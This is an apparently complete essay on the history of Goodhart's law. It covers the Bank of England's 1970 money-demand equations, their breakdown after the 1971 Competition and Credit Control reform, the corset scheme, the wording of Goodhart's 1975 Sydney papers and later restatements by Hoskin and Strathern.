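# Charles Goodhart's 1975 monetary policy papers and the original Goodhart's law

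## What the Bank of England believed about money before the 1971 reform

Charles Goodhart is a British economist who advised the Bank of England on monetary policy from 1968 to 1985. At a conference in Sydney in 1975, he remarked that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once a government relies on it for control, which economists now call Goodhart's law. He was thinking of a particular regularity that he had helped to estimate. The Bank had used it to argue for reforming British banking in 1971, and it broke down soon afterwards. What its collapse can prove therefore depends partly on how good the regularity was in the first place.

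### Money and the demand for it

Narrow money, or M1, consists of notes, coin and bank deposits that the holder can spend at once. Broad money, or M3, is M1 plus the other deposits that UK residents keep with banks, including large ones that earn interest. Velocity is national income in current prices divided by the stock of money, so an economy with an income of £40 billion and £10 billion of money has a velocity of 4.

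A demand-for-money function is an estimated equation that predicts how much money people and firms will hold. In its simple form it reads:

log M = a + b log y + c log P − d r

Here M is the quantity of money, y is real income, P is the price level and r is the interest rate on something people could hold instead of money, such as a government bond. Because the equation uses logs, b and c are elasticities. If b is 1.2, for example, a 1 per cent rise in real income goes with a 1.2 per cent rise in money holdings. The minus sign reflects the fact that people give up more interest by holding money when r is higher.

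Economists call the function stable if coefficients estimated from one run of years also fit the years that follow. A central bank with a stable function can turn it round:

r = (a + b log y + c log P − log M) / d

Given forecasts of income and prices, the money demand equation can be solved for the interest rate, r, at which the public will willingly hold a chosen money stock, M. The calculation fails if the coefficients shift. It is also of limited practical use if d, the coefficient on r, is very small, because even a modest change in M then requires a very large change in r.

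In *Whither Now?*, Goodhart (1997) recalled that when he arrived at the Bank in the 1960s, it had no resident expert in monetary theory, and his colleagues were content with the Radcliffe Report of 1959, the product of an official inquiry into the monetary system. The Radcliffe Committee had argued that many other assets were close substitutes for money, so if the quantity of money were reduced, people would make do with less of it, with little effect on interest rates or spending. Officials who believed this had no reason to control money as such, and they controlled bank lending instead.

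### Ceilings, the cartel and the IMF

The authorities restrained bank lending mostly through ceilings, official limits on how much each bank could lend, which were in force almost continuously from 1965. The Governor, Leslie O'Brien, set out the case for and against them in a December 1970 lecture, *Monetary management in the United Kingdom* (Bank of England, 1970). Ceilings were clear and worked quickly, but they restricted competition and drove credit into other channels. They were also difficult to reconcile with the British overdraft. Goodhart (2014), in *Competition and Credit Control*, a memoir that shares its title with the 1971 reform, pointed out that a customer with an agreed overdraft decides when to draw on it, so a bank could not be sure of staying under its ceiling. Customers who feared a squeeze also had good reason to draw early.

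The clearing banks, the large high-street banks, had a cartel. They agreed among themselves what to pay on deposits and the minimum to charge on loans, and moved both with Bank rate, the Bank of England's official lending rate. The gap between the two rates therefore stayed the same for years. This made the authorities' job simpler, but it meant nobody had data on what would happen if the gap changed.

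The challenge to these views came from the International Monetary Fund (IMF), which lends to countries short of foreign currency. Britain devalued the pound in November 1967 and applied to the IMF for a loan. According to *The 1981 Budget*, a history of British monetary targets, the Chancellor told the Fund that he expected the money supply to grow less in 1968 than in 1967, and the authorities told the banks to freeze their lending. In return for a further loan in 1969, the Fund wanted a limit on domestic credit expansion (DCE), which is roughly the growth of the money supply excluding the effect of any external surplus or deficit. The next Chancellor, Roy Jenkins, accepted a ceiling of £400 million for 1969/70. DCE had been about £1,225 million the year before, according to the Bank of England's *Commentary* (1969).

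Goodhart described how the International Monetary Fund calculated limits on domestic credit. It first agreed with the borrowing country on objectives for output, prices and the trade balance, which together implied a figure for national income in current prices. It put that figure and an interest rate into a demand-for-money function to estimate how much money the public would want. It then subtracted the money it expected to flow in from abroad to get the permissible growth of domestic credit. Any credit beyond that would finance spending the plan had not allowed for, and the government would have to curb it.

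A ceiling worked out in this way means very little if the demand for money is unpredictable, and the Radcliffe Committee had more or less said that it was. British loans now depended on a question that academics disputed, and in October 1968 the Bank set up an internal Money Supply Group to study it.

### The research of 1970

The main product was *The importance of money*, which the Bank published in its Quarterly Bulletin in 1970. In it, Goodhart and Andrew Crockett, a young colleague in the Bank's Economic Section, reviewed earlier studies, most of them American, and estimated equations for Britain. They had quarterly figures for M1 from 1955 to 1969. They also used M2, an intermediate measure that covered currency and all deposits at the London clearing banks. The figures for M3 began only in 1963, which left them with 26 observations.

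Their first attempt related money to income and an interest rate within the same quarter, and it did not work. The fit looked excellent, but only because money and income had both been rising for years, and most of the interest-rate coefficients had the wrong sign. They then allowed for delay, by assuming that people close only part of the gap between the money they hold and the money they want in any one quarter. In practice this adds the previous quarter's money stock to the equation. For M3, with the rate on three-month loans to local councils as r, the estimate was:

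log M3 = −0.54 + 0.24 log Y − 0.58 log(1 + r) + 0.83 log M3 (previous quarter)

Y is income in current prices, so it combines real income and the price level. Goodhart and Crockett tried to separate the two, but real income and prices had moved too closely together for the results to mean much. The coefficient of 0.83 implies that people closed about 17 per cent of the gap each quarter, or a little over half of it in a year.

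The interest-rate coefficients now had the expected negative sign for every measure of money, and the equations explained more than 99 per cent of the variation. Goodhart later called the results "quite stable" for both M1 and M3, and the Bank came to use them on that basis.

In the M3 equation, the coefficient on income is less than twice its standard error, so by the test that Goodhart and Crockett applied, it is not clearly different from zero. Most of the fit comes from the previous quarter's money stock, and a slow-moving series predicts itself well. When they re-estimated the equations on changes in money instead of levels, which is a tougher test, the equations never explained more than 22 per cent of the variation. They wrote that these results did not contradict the others but did not strongly confirm them either. I think "quite stable" should be read to mean only that the equations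 had not yet failed.

The effect of interest rates was also small in the short run. On these estimates, a rise of nearly two percentage points in the short rate would reduce M3 by only about 1 per cent in the first quarter. The equation left out the own rate, which is the interest paid on money. Goodhart and Crockett tried including the gap between the local-authority rate and Bank rate, using Bank rate as a proxy for what banks paid on deposits. The gap had the expected effect by itself, but it gave implausible results when the level of interest rates was also included, and they dropped it.

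Goodhart and Crockett acknowledged a more basic problem with the figures, which recorded how money behaved when nobody was trying to control it. For years the authorities had tried to keep interest rates steady. When incomes rose and people sold government bonds to get cash, the Bank bought many of those bonds, and the money supply rose to meet the demand. If the authorities changed the "rules of the game", Goodhart and Crockett wrote, "the old-established regularities might cease to apply". O'Brien said much the same in his lecture, and added that the Bank treated the monetary aggregates as guidelines, not targets. The Bank had therefore published the idea behind Goodhart's law five years before the Sydney papers, and before the regularity had broken.

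M3 became the preferred measure for reasons that had little to do with these equations, in which it performed no better than M1. Goodhart and Needham (2018), in *Historical reasons for the focus on broad monetary aggregates*, point to an old habit of British banks, which let customers make payments out of deposits that formally required notice. The line between M1 and the rest of M3 was blurred in practice. M3 also fitted the government's accounts. Bank deposits are the other side of bank assets, so officials could break down the growth of M3, approximately, like this:

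growth of M3 = government borrowing − government debt sold to the public outside the banks + bank lending to the private sector + net inflows from abroad

The first three items make up DCE, the quantity the IMF wanted to limit. M1 has no such breakdown, because people can move money between current and deposit accounts whenever they like. But the M3 breakdown is an accounting identity, so it holds whatever people do and gives no reason to expect the demand for M3 to be stable.

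### Competition and Credit Control

The Bank had wanted to end credit ceilings for years, and research on the demand for money gave it an argument for doing so. As Goodhart put it, if the demand for money is stable and falls when interest rates rise, the authorities can control the money supply by adjusting rates and do not need direct controls on credit.

The inference depended on two conditions that the research had not established. First, interest rates had to be free to move as far as the equation required. *The long road to 1981*, another history of the targets, cites an official paper of the period that called it unlikely any government would allow this. Second, the equation had to hold after the removal of the controls that were in force when the Bank collected its data. Treasury officials also feared a credit explosion. On Christmas Eve 1970 John Fforde, a senior Bank official, wrote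 an impassioned note urging the Bank to press ahead anyway, and over the following months the Treasury gave way.

The Bank of England issued *Competition and credit control* for consultation on 14 May 1971 and put it into operation that September. It ended the ceilings on lending, and the clearing banks were to give up their agreements on interest rates. It also replaced the cash and liquidity ratios, which had bound only the clearing banks, with a requirement that every bank hold at least 12½ per cent of its sterling deposits in specified reserve assets, such as Treasury bills and balances at the Bank of England. The Bank could require all banks to lodge Special Deposits with it, which earned the Treasury bill rate but which the banks could not lend. The Bank also stopped standing ready to buy government bonds with more than a year to run, so that their prices, and with them long-term interest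 rates, could move more freely.

The Bank of England planned to control money mainly by changing interest rates, with Special Deposits in support. Goodhart later thought that officials had trusted the reserve ratios far too much. A bank short of reserve assets could bid for more deposits and use them to buy the assets it needed. Banks had no reason to do this under the cartel and the lending ceilings, but the reform removed both at once.

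### Goodhart's papers of February 1971

Goodhart foresaw part of this. In 1969 he and two colleagues, Tony Coleby and Bill White, each wrote an internal note on what would happen after lending ceilings ended. All three argued that the Bank would still need the power to restrain banks from bidding for funds, or interest rates might spiral upwards. In February 1971, as the reform took shape, the Bank asked how it would affect lending. Goodhart made forecasts from British data, while White studied Canada, which had loosened its banking law in 1967.

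Goodhart expected "a very considerable jump" in lending to persons. He thought the Bank could control the monetary aggregates reasonably well over the medium term with rate changes that were large by past standards, but not within a single quarter unless it was ready for "really violent" movements. He also wanted the Bank to make M1 its main guide, because he expected that once banks were free to compete, people would move large and unpredictable amounts into and out of the interest-bearing part of M3, and that these shifts would mean little for the economy. He acknowledged that M3 was the official index, that DCE related to M3 and not to M1, and that the monthly figures for M1 were inadequate. He wanted the Bank to consider keeping a power to cap the rates that banks offered for deposits, in case competition became disorderly.

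Goodhart went back to the files four decades later and traced how these drafts fed into a paper that the Bank sent to the Treasury. In that paper, the Bank relied on a finding from the 1970 research that lending ceilings had had no significant effect on M3. It reasoned that if imposing ceilings had not lowered M3, removing them should not raise it, because banks would change the mix of their assets while the total stayed much the same. Goodhart later noted that this argument was flawed, though it might have held if the cartel had stayed in place. The evidence came entirely from years when banks could not compete on deposit rates.

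The paper only hinted at the warning about short-run control, though an expert might notice it. It also made the case for M1 in a much weaker form, and no shift to M1 followed. Goodhart maintained that everything in the paper was accurate on its own terms, but he conceded that the Bank had drafted it to calm the Treasury's fears and had withheld the worries of some of its staff.

The paper did not include the power to cap deposit rates. The public document of May 1971 did allow for possible limits on the terms banks offered for savings deposits, but their purpose was to protect savings banks and building societies, the main mortgage lenders, from losing small savers. In April 1973, however, the Treasury minister John Nott told Parliament that the banks' new competition for funds had mainly affected large deposits (Hansard, 1973).

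## How the M3 equation failed, 1971 to 1974

In March 1972, six months after the reform, the Bank of England published another study of the demand for money. Its author, Lionel Price, concluded that demand-for-money equations were accurate enough to be a useful guide for monetary policy, but M3 was already growing faster than such equations predicted. Graham Hacche, of the Bank's Economic Section, measured their errors in *The demand for money in the United Kingdom* (1974). He estimated equations on data from before the reform, then checked their forecasts against the ten quarters that followed.

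### Hacche's forecast test

Like Goodhart and Crockett, Hacche assumed that each quarter people close a fixed share of the gap between the money they hold, M, and the money they want, M*:

log M − log M₋₁ = (1 − γ)(log M* − log M₋₁)

M₋₁ is the previous quarter's money stock, and γ is the share of the gap that remains at the end of the quarter. If all prices doubled, Hacche supposed, people would eventually want twice as much money. This spared him from estimating a separate price effect, which had defeated Goodhart and Crockett. For M3, with data from late 1963 to the third quarter of 1971, he obtained:

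log M3 = constant + 0.162 log Y + 0.359 log P − 0.513 log(1 + r) + 0.641 log M3 (previous quarter)

Here Y is real income, and r is again the rate on three-month loans to local councils. When real income rises by 1 per cent, M3 rises by 0.162 per cent in the first quarter. In the next quarter it rises by 0.641 times as much, or 0.104 per cent, and so on in ever smaller steps. The steps add up to the long-run elasticity:

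0.162 / (1 − 0.641) = 0.45

The equation showed signs of trouble before the forecasts began. Its income coefficient was only 1.3 times its standard error, so it was not clearly different from zero. Price had estimated the long-run income elasticity at about 2.5 in one of his equations, using data that ended only three quarters earlier. He had let the price effect vary freely, which accounts for some of the difference, but a small change of method should not change a well-established estimate that much.

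Hacche then used the actual figures for income, prices, interest rates and the previous quarter's money stock to forecast each quarter from 1971 IV to 1974 I. This was a lenient test, because an error in one quarter did not carry over into the next. If the equation still held, its forecasts should have been off by more than two standard errors, or about 1.9 per cent of the money stock, roughly once in twenty quarters. They were too low by more than that in eight of the ten quarters, and slightly too low in a ninth.

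The M1 equation was off by more than two of its standard errors only twice. The equation for companies' holdings of M3 had the largest errors, including one of over 11 per cent in the third quarter of 1973. The equation for personal holdings did well until early 1973, then underpredicted them by growing amounts. From the third quarter of 1971 to the first quarter of 1974, M1 grew by about 20 per cent, M3 by about 75 per cent and companies' M3 by about 100 per cent.

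### How banks came to bid for deposits

Hacche thought the equations might have been faulty from the start, but he put most weight on a change in how banks behaved. Until September 1971 the clearing banks paid a standard two percentage points below Bank rate on deposit accounts. A company with a large sum to spare could often earn more interest by lending it to a local council. After the reform, the clearing banks paid more on deposits above £10,000 or £25,000, and for the first time they bid for wholesale deposits, which are very large deposits at market interest rates.

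The clearing banks also began to issue certificates of deposit in their own names, joining a market that had existed since 1968. A certificate is a tradable receipt for a large deposit. It pays a market rate of interest, and its holder can sell it for cash before it matures. Between September 1971 and the end of 1972, the value of certificates owned by companies and other private holders outside the banks rose from about £420 million to £1,470 million.

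When r rises, people have little reason to move out of M3 if banks raise their deposit rates too. The 1970 equation had left out the rate paid on deposits (the own rate), and the cartel had hidden how much the omission mattered.

The pattern of errors fits this explanation. The equation for M1, which excluded deposits that needed notice, did best, and the equation for companies, which made most use of wholesale deposits, did worst. The velocity of M1 rose with interest rates, as the old equations implied, while the velocity of M3 fell sharply. Canada's broad money had also grown unusually fast after its reform of 1967. But the banks' statistics did not separate deposits paying market rates from the rest, so Hacche could not show directly how much of the growth came from them. Certificates of deposit were still only about a twentieth of M3 at the end of 1972. He also could not explain the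 surge in personal holdings in 1973.

### Borrowing in order to deposit

The reform had also freed lending rates, but these moved more slowly than wholesale deposit rates, which could change at any time. Banks set overdraft rates at a margin over their base rates, which they changed by administrative decision, and the largest companies paid one percentage point over base. When market rates rose quickly, the gap between what a bank charged on loans and what it paid on deposits narrowed, and several times in 1972 and 1973 it turned negative for the best customers.

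Suppose, with purely illustrative figures, that base rate is 10 per cent and a large company can borrow at 11 per cent. Three-month certificates of deposit pay 12.5 per cent. The company draws £10 million on its overdraft and buys certificates:

- interest on the overdraft for three months: £10 million × 11% × ¼ = £275,000
- interest on the certificates: £10 million × 12.5% × ¼ = £312,500
- profit: £37,500

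Bank lending and M3 have each risen by £10 million, although the company has bought nothing and has gained only £37,500. This practice was known as round-tripping, and officials also called it the merry-go-round.

A narrow gap had a similar effect even when it stayed positive. If certificates pay 10.5 per cent in the same example, it costs the company only £12,500 a quarter to keep £10 million on deposit while owing the bank £10 million. It may well pay that to be sure of having cash, especially if it fears that lending ceilings will return. Goodhart later described the choice facing any firm with both a deposit and an unused overdraft. When a bill arrives, the firm can run down the deposit or draw on the overdraft, and the gap between the two interest rates determines which is cheaper.

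Pure round-tripping probably accounted for a small part of the growth in M3. Goodhart quotes a Treasury study of the six banking months to the autumn of 1973, when M3 rose by £3,700 million, about £1,000 million more than forecast, mainly because officials had underestimated bank lending by £890 million. The study attributed perhaps a third of the discrepancy to round-tripping, which is about £300 million, or less than a tenth of the growth in M3. Nobody measured the more diffuse effect of a narrow gap, which may have been larger.

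The Bank of England's remedies made the problem worse. By December 1973 its calls for Special Deposits, which did not count as reserve assets, had reached 5 per cent of the deposits covered by the scheme. According to the Bank's 1982 review, *The supplementary special deposits scheme*, the banks responded mostly by bidding for more wholesale deposits to buy reserve assets, rather than by lending less. Their bidding pushed deposit rates up.

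The extra demand for reserve assets such as Treasury bills pushed their yields down relative to other rates. From October 1972 the Bank set its official lending rate by a formula based on the Treasury bill rate, so lower bill yields reduced the pressure on the lending rate to rise. Banks' base rates tended to follow the lending rate. A call for Special Deposits therefore raised the rate at which companies could deposit while holding back the rate at which they could borrow. An ordinary rise in market rates could also increase M3 for a time, because base rates lagged.

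### Adding the own rate

Hacche next extended the data to the end of 1972, which added five quarters of the new system. The M3 equation without an own rate now gave nonsensical results. The coefficient on the previous quarter's money stock rose from 0.641 to 1.013, which implies that people widen any gap between the money they have and the money they want. The formula for the long-run income elasticity then gives about −11.

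Including the rate on certificates of deposit brought the lag coefficient back to 0.824 and the long-run income elasticity to almost exactly 1. The coefficient on the own rate was 1.173, more than twice its standard error, and the coefficient on the rate for loans to local councils was −0.693. The new equation forecast the five quarters from 1973 I to 1974 I much better than the old one did. It predicted too little money in two quarters and too much in three, and only one error exceeded two standard errors.

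On these estimates, if both interest rates rise by one percentage point, the first increases M3 by more than the second reduces it. A general rise in short-term rates would therefore increase the money stock, whereas the Bank's original plan was to use higher rates to restrain it.

However, the repair was fragile. Hacche set the own rate at zero before the last quarter of 1971 and used the certificate rate afterwards, assuming that deposit rates had not mattered until then, so the variable partly just marks the date of the reform. He tried four versions and chose among them partly by how well they forecast, so the forecasts were not a fully independent test. The version that used the banks' actual deposit rates before the reform often gave an insignificant result. A tax advantage had also made certificates unusually attractive until the 1973 Budget removed it. Hacche himself warned that five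 quarters might reflect a temporary adjustment, and that it was unwise to expect stable money equations when the rules for banks were changing.

### More demand for money, or too much of it?

Michael Artis, a professor at Swansea, and Mervyn Lewis, a visiting colleague from Adelaide, had already offered another explanation. In *The demand for money*, Artis and Lewis (1974) argued that people were holding more money than they wanted. Goodhart and Lewis (2017) recount in *Michael John Artis*, a memoir of Artis, that he and Lewis re-estimated twelve versions of the standard equation on data up to 1970. The forecasts for both M1 and M3 were quite good for 1971 but disastrous for 1972 and the first half of 1973. Artis and Lewis then allowed for certificates of deposit, the own rate and the variability of bond prices, but most of the overshoot remained.

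They reasoned that somebody must hold every pound in existence, but need not want to hold it for long. If new money arrives quickly, people can accumulate more than they want before they can spend it or buy other assets. They suggested this might have happened in 1972 and 1973 because of large tax cuts and spending increases, the floating of the pound, the end of lending ceilings and the Bank's new tactics in the bond market. In that case, the demand for money could have been stable all along, and the equations would have failed because they assumed that people wanted all the money they held.

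Hacche replied with four objections:

- there seemed to be no excess of M1
- there was no excess in personal holdings of M3 during 1972
- companies with unwanted money should not have been borrowing so heavily, or investing less than forecasters expected
- the authorities influenced money through interest rates and did not fix its quantity, so it was unclear how supply could exceed demand

The third objection is weakened by the fact that the company that borrows need not be the one that ends up with the deposit. The fourth would be decisive if people adjusted their holdings at once, but Hacche's own equation assumes that they take several quarters. During that time, a burst of lending can leave them with money they did not plan to hold.

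Artis and Lewis (1976), in *The Demand for Money in the United Kingdom*, then estimated equations in which the economy adjusted to the supply of money. In one, national income rose until people wanted to hold the money they had, and 90 per cent of the adjustment took twenty months. Adding the data for 1971 and 1972 disturbed this equation less than the standard one. In another, the interest rate adjusted instead. In 1984 they returned to a simple relation between long-term interest rates and the ratio of money to income. It fitted the years from 1958 to 1981 well except for 1973 to 1976, and they attributed the exception to surges in the supply of money. This explanation is difficult to refute because it sets aside the most awkward years, and the fit in other years cannot show what happened in those.

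Later work also weakened Hacche's first objection. In *Sensitivity and Stability of the U.K. Demand for Money Function*, Mills (1975) tested twelve equations for M1, M3 and the company and personal parts of M3, and found a break after the reform in every one. He had only ten quarters of post-reform data, and he thought nobody could yet test the excess-supply theory. R. T. Coghlan reported in *A transactions demand for money*, a 1978 Bank of England study, that Hacche's M1 equation had broken down on later data.

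Coghlan doubted that anyone had found a stable equation for M1 before 1971. When he estimated the usual kind of equation on 1960s data, its coefficients changed considerably with the choice of years. He then allowed income, prices and interest rates to affect money with different delays, and obtained an equation for M1 that stayed stable through the reform and correctly forecast its rapid growth in 1977. Hendry and Mizon (1978), in *Serial Correlation as a Convenient Simplification, not a Nuisance*, similarly criticised the Bank's work for considering too narrow a range of equations. The apparent collapse of the M1 relationship may therefore have been mostly a fault in the original equation, but Coghlan accepted that the M3 relationship did seem to have broken down.

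Hacche's account explains why the trouble was concentrated in companies' interest-bearing deposits, whereas a general excess of money does not. Artis and Lewis better explain why allowing for the own rate left so much of the growth unaccounted for. Both accounts could be partly right, and the data of the time could not show how much each contributed.

### The corset

Goodhart spent much of 1972 and 1973 on leave, writing a textbook. In a note of 9 November 1973, soon after his return, he told the Governors that the main problem was the pattern of interest rates, and that the Bank needed to drive a wedge between what banks paid on deposits and what they charged on loans. He preferred to persuade the clearing banks to link their lending rates to market rates, using the threat of a compulsory scheme.

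This plan was out of date within a week. On 13 November the Bank raised its lending rate to 13 per cent, and two days later the Chancellor, Anthony Barber, passed on a demand from the Prime Minister, Edward Heath, for a way to control money without further rate increases. Goodhart's second paper, dated 19 November, compared four methods: ceilings on lending, a levy on additional lending, a cap on deposit rates, and a levy on additional interest-bearing deposits.

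Goodhart thought ceilings were the worst option. They were rigid and hard to negotiate, and the Bank's research had found no clear effect on M3. If banks and their customers expected ceilings to return, they would expand lending beforehand to secure a higher starting point. A levy on deposits would act directly on the bidding that had caused the trouble, and banks could still exceed the limit at a price. Goodhart acknowledged that the levy would do little to the economy, since borrowers would find credit elsewhere. The aim was to make the monetary statistics look better, "a cosmetic job".

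On 17 December 1973 the Bank of England announced the supplementary special deposits scheme, commonly called the corset. Each bank could increase its interest-bearing deposits by up to 8 per cent over the first six months and 1½ per cent a month after that. If it exceeded the limit, it had to place part of the excess with the Bank at no interest. The required share was 5 per cent of the excess up to 1 per cent over the limit, 25 per cent of the excess between 1 and 3 per cent over, and 50 per cent of anything beyond that.

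A hypothetical bank with a limit of £1,000 million and deposits of £1,050 million would owe 5 per cent of the first £10 million above the limit, 25 per cent of the next £20 million and 50 per cent of the last £20 million, a total of £15.5 million. In the top band it must raise £2 for every £1 it lends, because the other £1 is held at the Bank of England and earns no interest. If deposits cost 13 per cent, the bank must charge more than 26 per cent to profit from the loan.

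The corset operated until February 1975, again from November 1976 to August 1977, and finally from June 1978 to June 1980. In each period wholesale deposit rates fell relative to base rates, creating the gap Goodhart had wanted. The Bank of England acknowledged that the corset's effect on credit was harder to judge, because each time it came with other measures. The first announcement, for example, included a £1,200 million cut in planned public spending, and demand for credit weakened during 1974 anyway.

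Banks also found ways to help companies borrow without taking controlled deposits. A bank could guarantee a company's bill, a promise to pay on a fixed date, and the company could then sell the bill to an investor outside the banking system. The investor held something almost as safe and easy to sell as a certificate of deposit, but the transaction appeared in neither the bank's deposits nor M3. The value of these bills rose from £350 million to £500 million during the first period of the corset and reached nearly £2,700 million during the third.

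Goodhart had expected a control on deposits to be easier to lift and reimpose than one on lending, because banks that feared its return would be wary of promising loans they might struggle to fund. But when the control was lifted, banks built up deposits to raise the base for their next limit. Between July 1977 and June 1978 their controlled deposits grew by 21 per cent, while sterling M3, which excludes foreign-currency deposits, grew by 14 per cent. In February 1978 a Treasury minister warned that the scheme could return without notice, with limits based on deposits from before the announcement (Hansard, 1978). When it returned that June, the Bank based the limits on deposits from November 1977 to April 1978.

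The government abolished exchange controls in October 1979, and British residents could then hold sterling deposits with banks abroad and borrow from them. The Governor asked British banks not to use this route to avoid the corset, but he could not bind foreign banks. In March 1980 the authorities announced that the corset would end in June. In the banking month of July, bills held outside the banks fell by £1,000 million, private deposits rose by £3,000 million, and the interest-bearing deposits that the corset had controlled grew by about 14 per cent.

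## The Sydney papers of 1975 and the exact wording of the law

In July 1975, five months after the Bank of England first lifted the corset, Goodhart attended a Reserve Bank of Australia conference on monetary economics in Sydney. He recalled in *Whither Now?* that he was one of three visitors, with the American economists James Tobin and Richard Cooper. The proceedings contain two papers by him, "Problems of Monetary Management: The U.K. Experience" and "Monetary Relationships: A View from Threadneedle Street".

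### The two papers and their printings

"Problems of Monetary Management" deals with the troubles that followed the 1971 reform. In the version reprinted as a chapter of his book *Monetary Theory and Practice* (1984), Goodhart called the experience of running the new system "troublesome and at times unhappy". He meant to use recent British events to illustrate general points that might apply in several countries.

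Goodhart drew on the British studies of the demand for money, including his own with Crockett, and on a speech that O'Brien gave in 1971. He also cited work by the economist Case Sprenkle on how much money large firms hold, and a 1963 essay in which Tobin argued that the volume of bank deposits depends on what banks can profitably lend and pay. Both works bear directly on 1972 and 1973, when banks competed for the deposits of large companies. One work cited in the reprint dates from November 1980, so he must have updated at least the notes after the conference.

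The title of "Monetary Relationships" mentions Threadneedle Street, the Bank of England's address, and suggests a central banker's view of equations like the one for M3. None of the later writers discussed below describes the paper's argument. The Reserve Bank of Australia's bibliography of its research identified "Problems of Monetary Management" as the first paper to refer to the law. People still confuse the two papers. The blog post *Goodhart's Law, or duck-shoving* (2025) credits the law to "Monetary Relationships" but gives its pages as 1 to 20, which a library catalogue lists for "Problems of Monetary Management".

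The catalogue dates the first printing to 1975, but the Reserve Bank dates its two volumes to 1976. They contain revised versions of seven conference papers and two additional papers, which the bibliography does not identify. Goodhart may therefore have delivered only one of his two papers in Sydney, and what he said there may have differed from the printed text. The economist Anthony Courakis included "Problems of Monetary Management" in a 1981 collection, *Inflation, depression and economic policy in the West*, where the law is on page 116. It is on page 96 of the 1984 book.

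### What Goodhart wrote

The law, in Goodhart's words, is that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon ...". Alec Chrystal and Paul Mizen, two British economists who reviewed the law's history in 2003, quoted it with the opening words "Ignoring Goodhart's law", which later writers usually leave out.

The opening presents the law as a caveat rather than a conclusion. Goodhart acknowledged that a past relationship might not survive its use in policy, then set the objection aside and continued, much as someone might ignore friction when calculating how long a ball will take to reach a wall. He was also joking, since he asked his readers to ignore a law that they had never heard of and that he had named after himself. The remark comes early in the paper, on the sixth page of a 31-page chapter.

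In *Whither Now?* Goodhart called the law a "jocular footnote" and a quip, but he worded it differently. In this version, the law applies "whenever a government seeks to rely on" a regularity "for control purposes", and the regularity "will collapse". He put this wording in quotation marks, probably from memory. It makes a stronger claim because it omits "tend to". It also covers more cases in one respect, because a government can rely on a regularity when designing a policy, before putting any pressure on that regularity.

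In a later first-person account, *Goodhart's law*, Goodhart quoted the original wording and called it a "humorous, throwaway line". He said it was based on limited empirical observation with no deeper analysis behind it, unlike the Lucas critique, Robert Lucas's argument that people adapt when policy changes.

### The law phrase by phrase

A "statistical regularity" is a relationship between things, such as the 1970 equation that linked M3 to income and interest rates. M3 by itself is only a quantity, and the Bank could still add up deposits correctly after the equation failed. "Observed" means that someone found the relationship in data, which excludes the accounting breakdown of M3, since that is true by definition.

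Steele (1999), in *What is Goodhart's Law?*, argued that the law concerns relationships that are genuine but depend on the institutions of the time. In his example, sales of wedding rings in April predict weddings in June, and births a year or so later. If a government restricted the sale of rings to slow population growth, couples would marry without them. Steele also quoted a more cautious statement by Goodhart, that past relationships depended on the policy aims of their time and that there was "no guarantee of their exact continuation" if policy changed. This statement, which is close to the warning in the 1970 paper with Crockett, means that a relationship may fail, whereas the law is that it usually will.

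The words "tend to" allow for exceptions, so one equation that survives does not refute the law. But Goodhart did not specify how often relationships should collapse, or how soon. Many economic relationships break down eventually even if nobody uses them for control, so evidence for the law would have to show that those used for control break down more often or more severely.

"Pressure" must mean more than observation, since the Bank had published money figures for years without obvious harm to the equations. The word doesn't specify who responds to the pressure, or why. McIntyre (2000) noted that the 1990–91 edition of *Pears Cyclopaedia*, a popular reference book, gave a reason, which was that financial institutions can "easily devise new types of financial assets". This fairly describes the bills that companies sold outside the banks to get round the corset, but not what happened in 1972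 and 1973, when the new certificates of deposit were part of M3 and made it grow faster.

"Control purposes" implies that someone uses one variable to control another. The Bank planned to control the money stock with interest rates, and people who wanted money targets hoped to control inflation with the money stock. Both plans needed a stable demand for money. If people decide to hold 10 per cent more M3 at the same income, prices and interest rates, the Bank will choose the wrong interest rate for its desired money stock, and the money stock will be a misleading guide to spending.

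### How regularities became measures

The best-known version of the law, "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern rather than Goodhart. It appears in *'Improving ratings'* (1997), her article about the growth of audit in British universities. She took the law up from Keith Hoskin, who had given it as "every measure which becomes a target becomes a bad measure" in a 1996 book chapter on the history of accountability. Her example was the upper second-class degree, which distinguishes less between students the more that they and their universities come to expect it.

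| Version | What fails | When | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goodhart, 1975 | "any observed statistical regularity" | "once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes" | it "will tend to collapse" |
| Goodhart, 1997 | "a previously observed statistical regularity" | when a government "seeks to rely on" it for control | it "will collapse" |
| Hoskin, 1996 | "every measure" | when it "becomes a target" | it "becomes a bad measure" |
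| Strathern, 1997 | "a measure" | when it "becomes a target" | it "ceases to be a good measure" |

Hoskin and Strathern replaced the relationship with a measure and control with a target, and they dropped "tend to". Their version of the law applies most naturally to people judged by a number. *Notes on Targeting* (2023), by the New Zealand economist Brian Easton, describes hospitals with a target for emergency department waiting times. Staff keep patients in ambulances outside before the clock starts, so the recorded time falls even though patients wait just as long.

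Nobody judged British companies or banks by M3 in 1972. Round-tripping inflated M3 without any new spending, but companies did it to earn interest and would have done the same if the Bank of England had never calculated M3.

Davies, in *goodhart as epistemologist*, objected that the popular version is not always true. A thermostat measures and targets a room's temperature, and the temperature remains a good measure of what the thermostat is meant to control. Davies took the law to be about proxies, meaning things that policymakers can measure and believe are related to what they care about. This is closer to the 1975 wording, although he named the wrong proxy. He thought Goodhart was discussing M0 (cash and banks' balances at the Bank of England), but the equation that failed was for M3.

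Other versions have moved further from Goodhart's wording. Parker, Parsons and Azevedo, in *Goodhart's Law*, a glossary entry for researchers, first define it as the observation that measuring something changes behaviour, then quote Strathern's sentence about targets. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, remarked that people had broadened the term so much that it may have become ambiguous.

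Goodhart did not object to Strathern's sentence, which he described as a restatement of the same concept, but he kept the 1975 wording in his own work, including an article on the euro area's monetary policy (Goodhart, 2006). He later applied the law to deliberate manipulation as well. In *Goodhart's Law and Machine Learning*, Hennessy and Goodhart (2023) modelled people who know the formula used to score them, as credit applicants might.

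Suppose that the formula adds β points for each unit of some characteristic, and that overstating the characteristic by a units costs the applicant (c/2)a². The applicant gains βa points, and if each point is worth one unit of cost, the best choice is:

a = β / c

This raises the predicted score by β × β/c, or β²/c. Everyone's score rises by the same amount, so a statistician who knows c can subtract β²/c from every score and recover the original predictions. Applicants still spend resources on manipulation, although they gain nothing from it. In this model the relationship does not have to collapse if the statistician knows how people will respond. The Bank had no way to gain such knowledge before 1971, while the cartel was in place.

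### The comparison between countries

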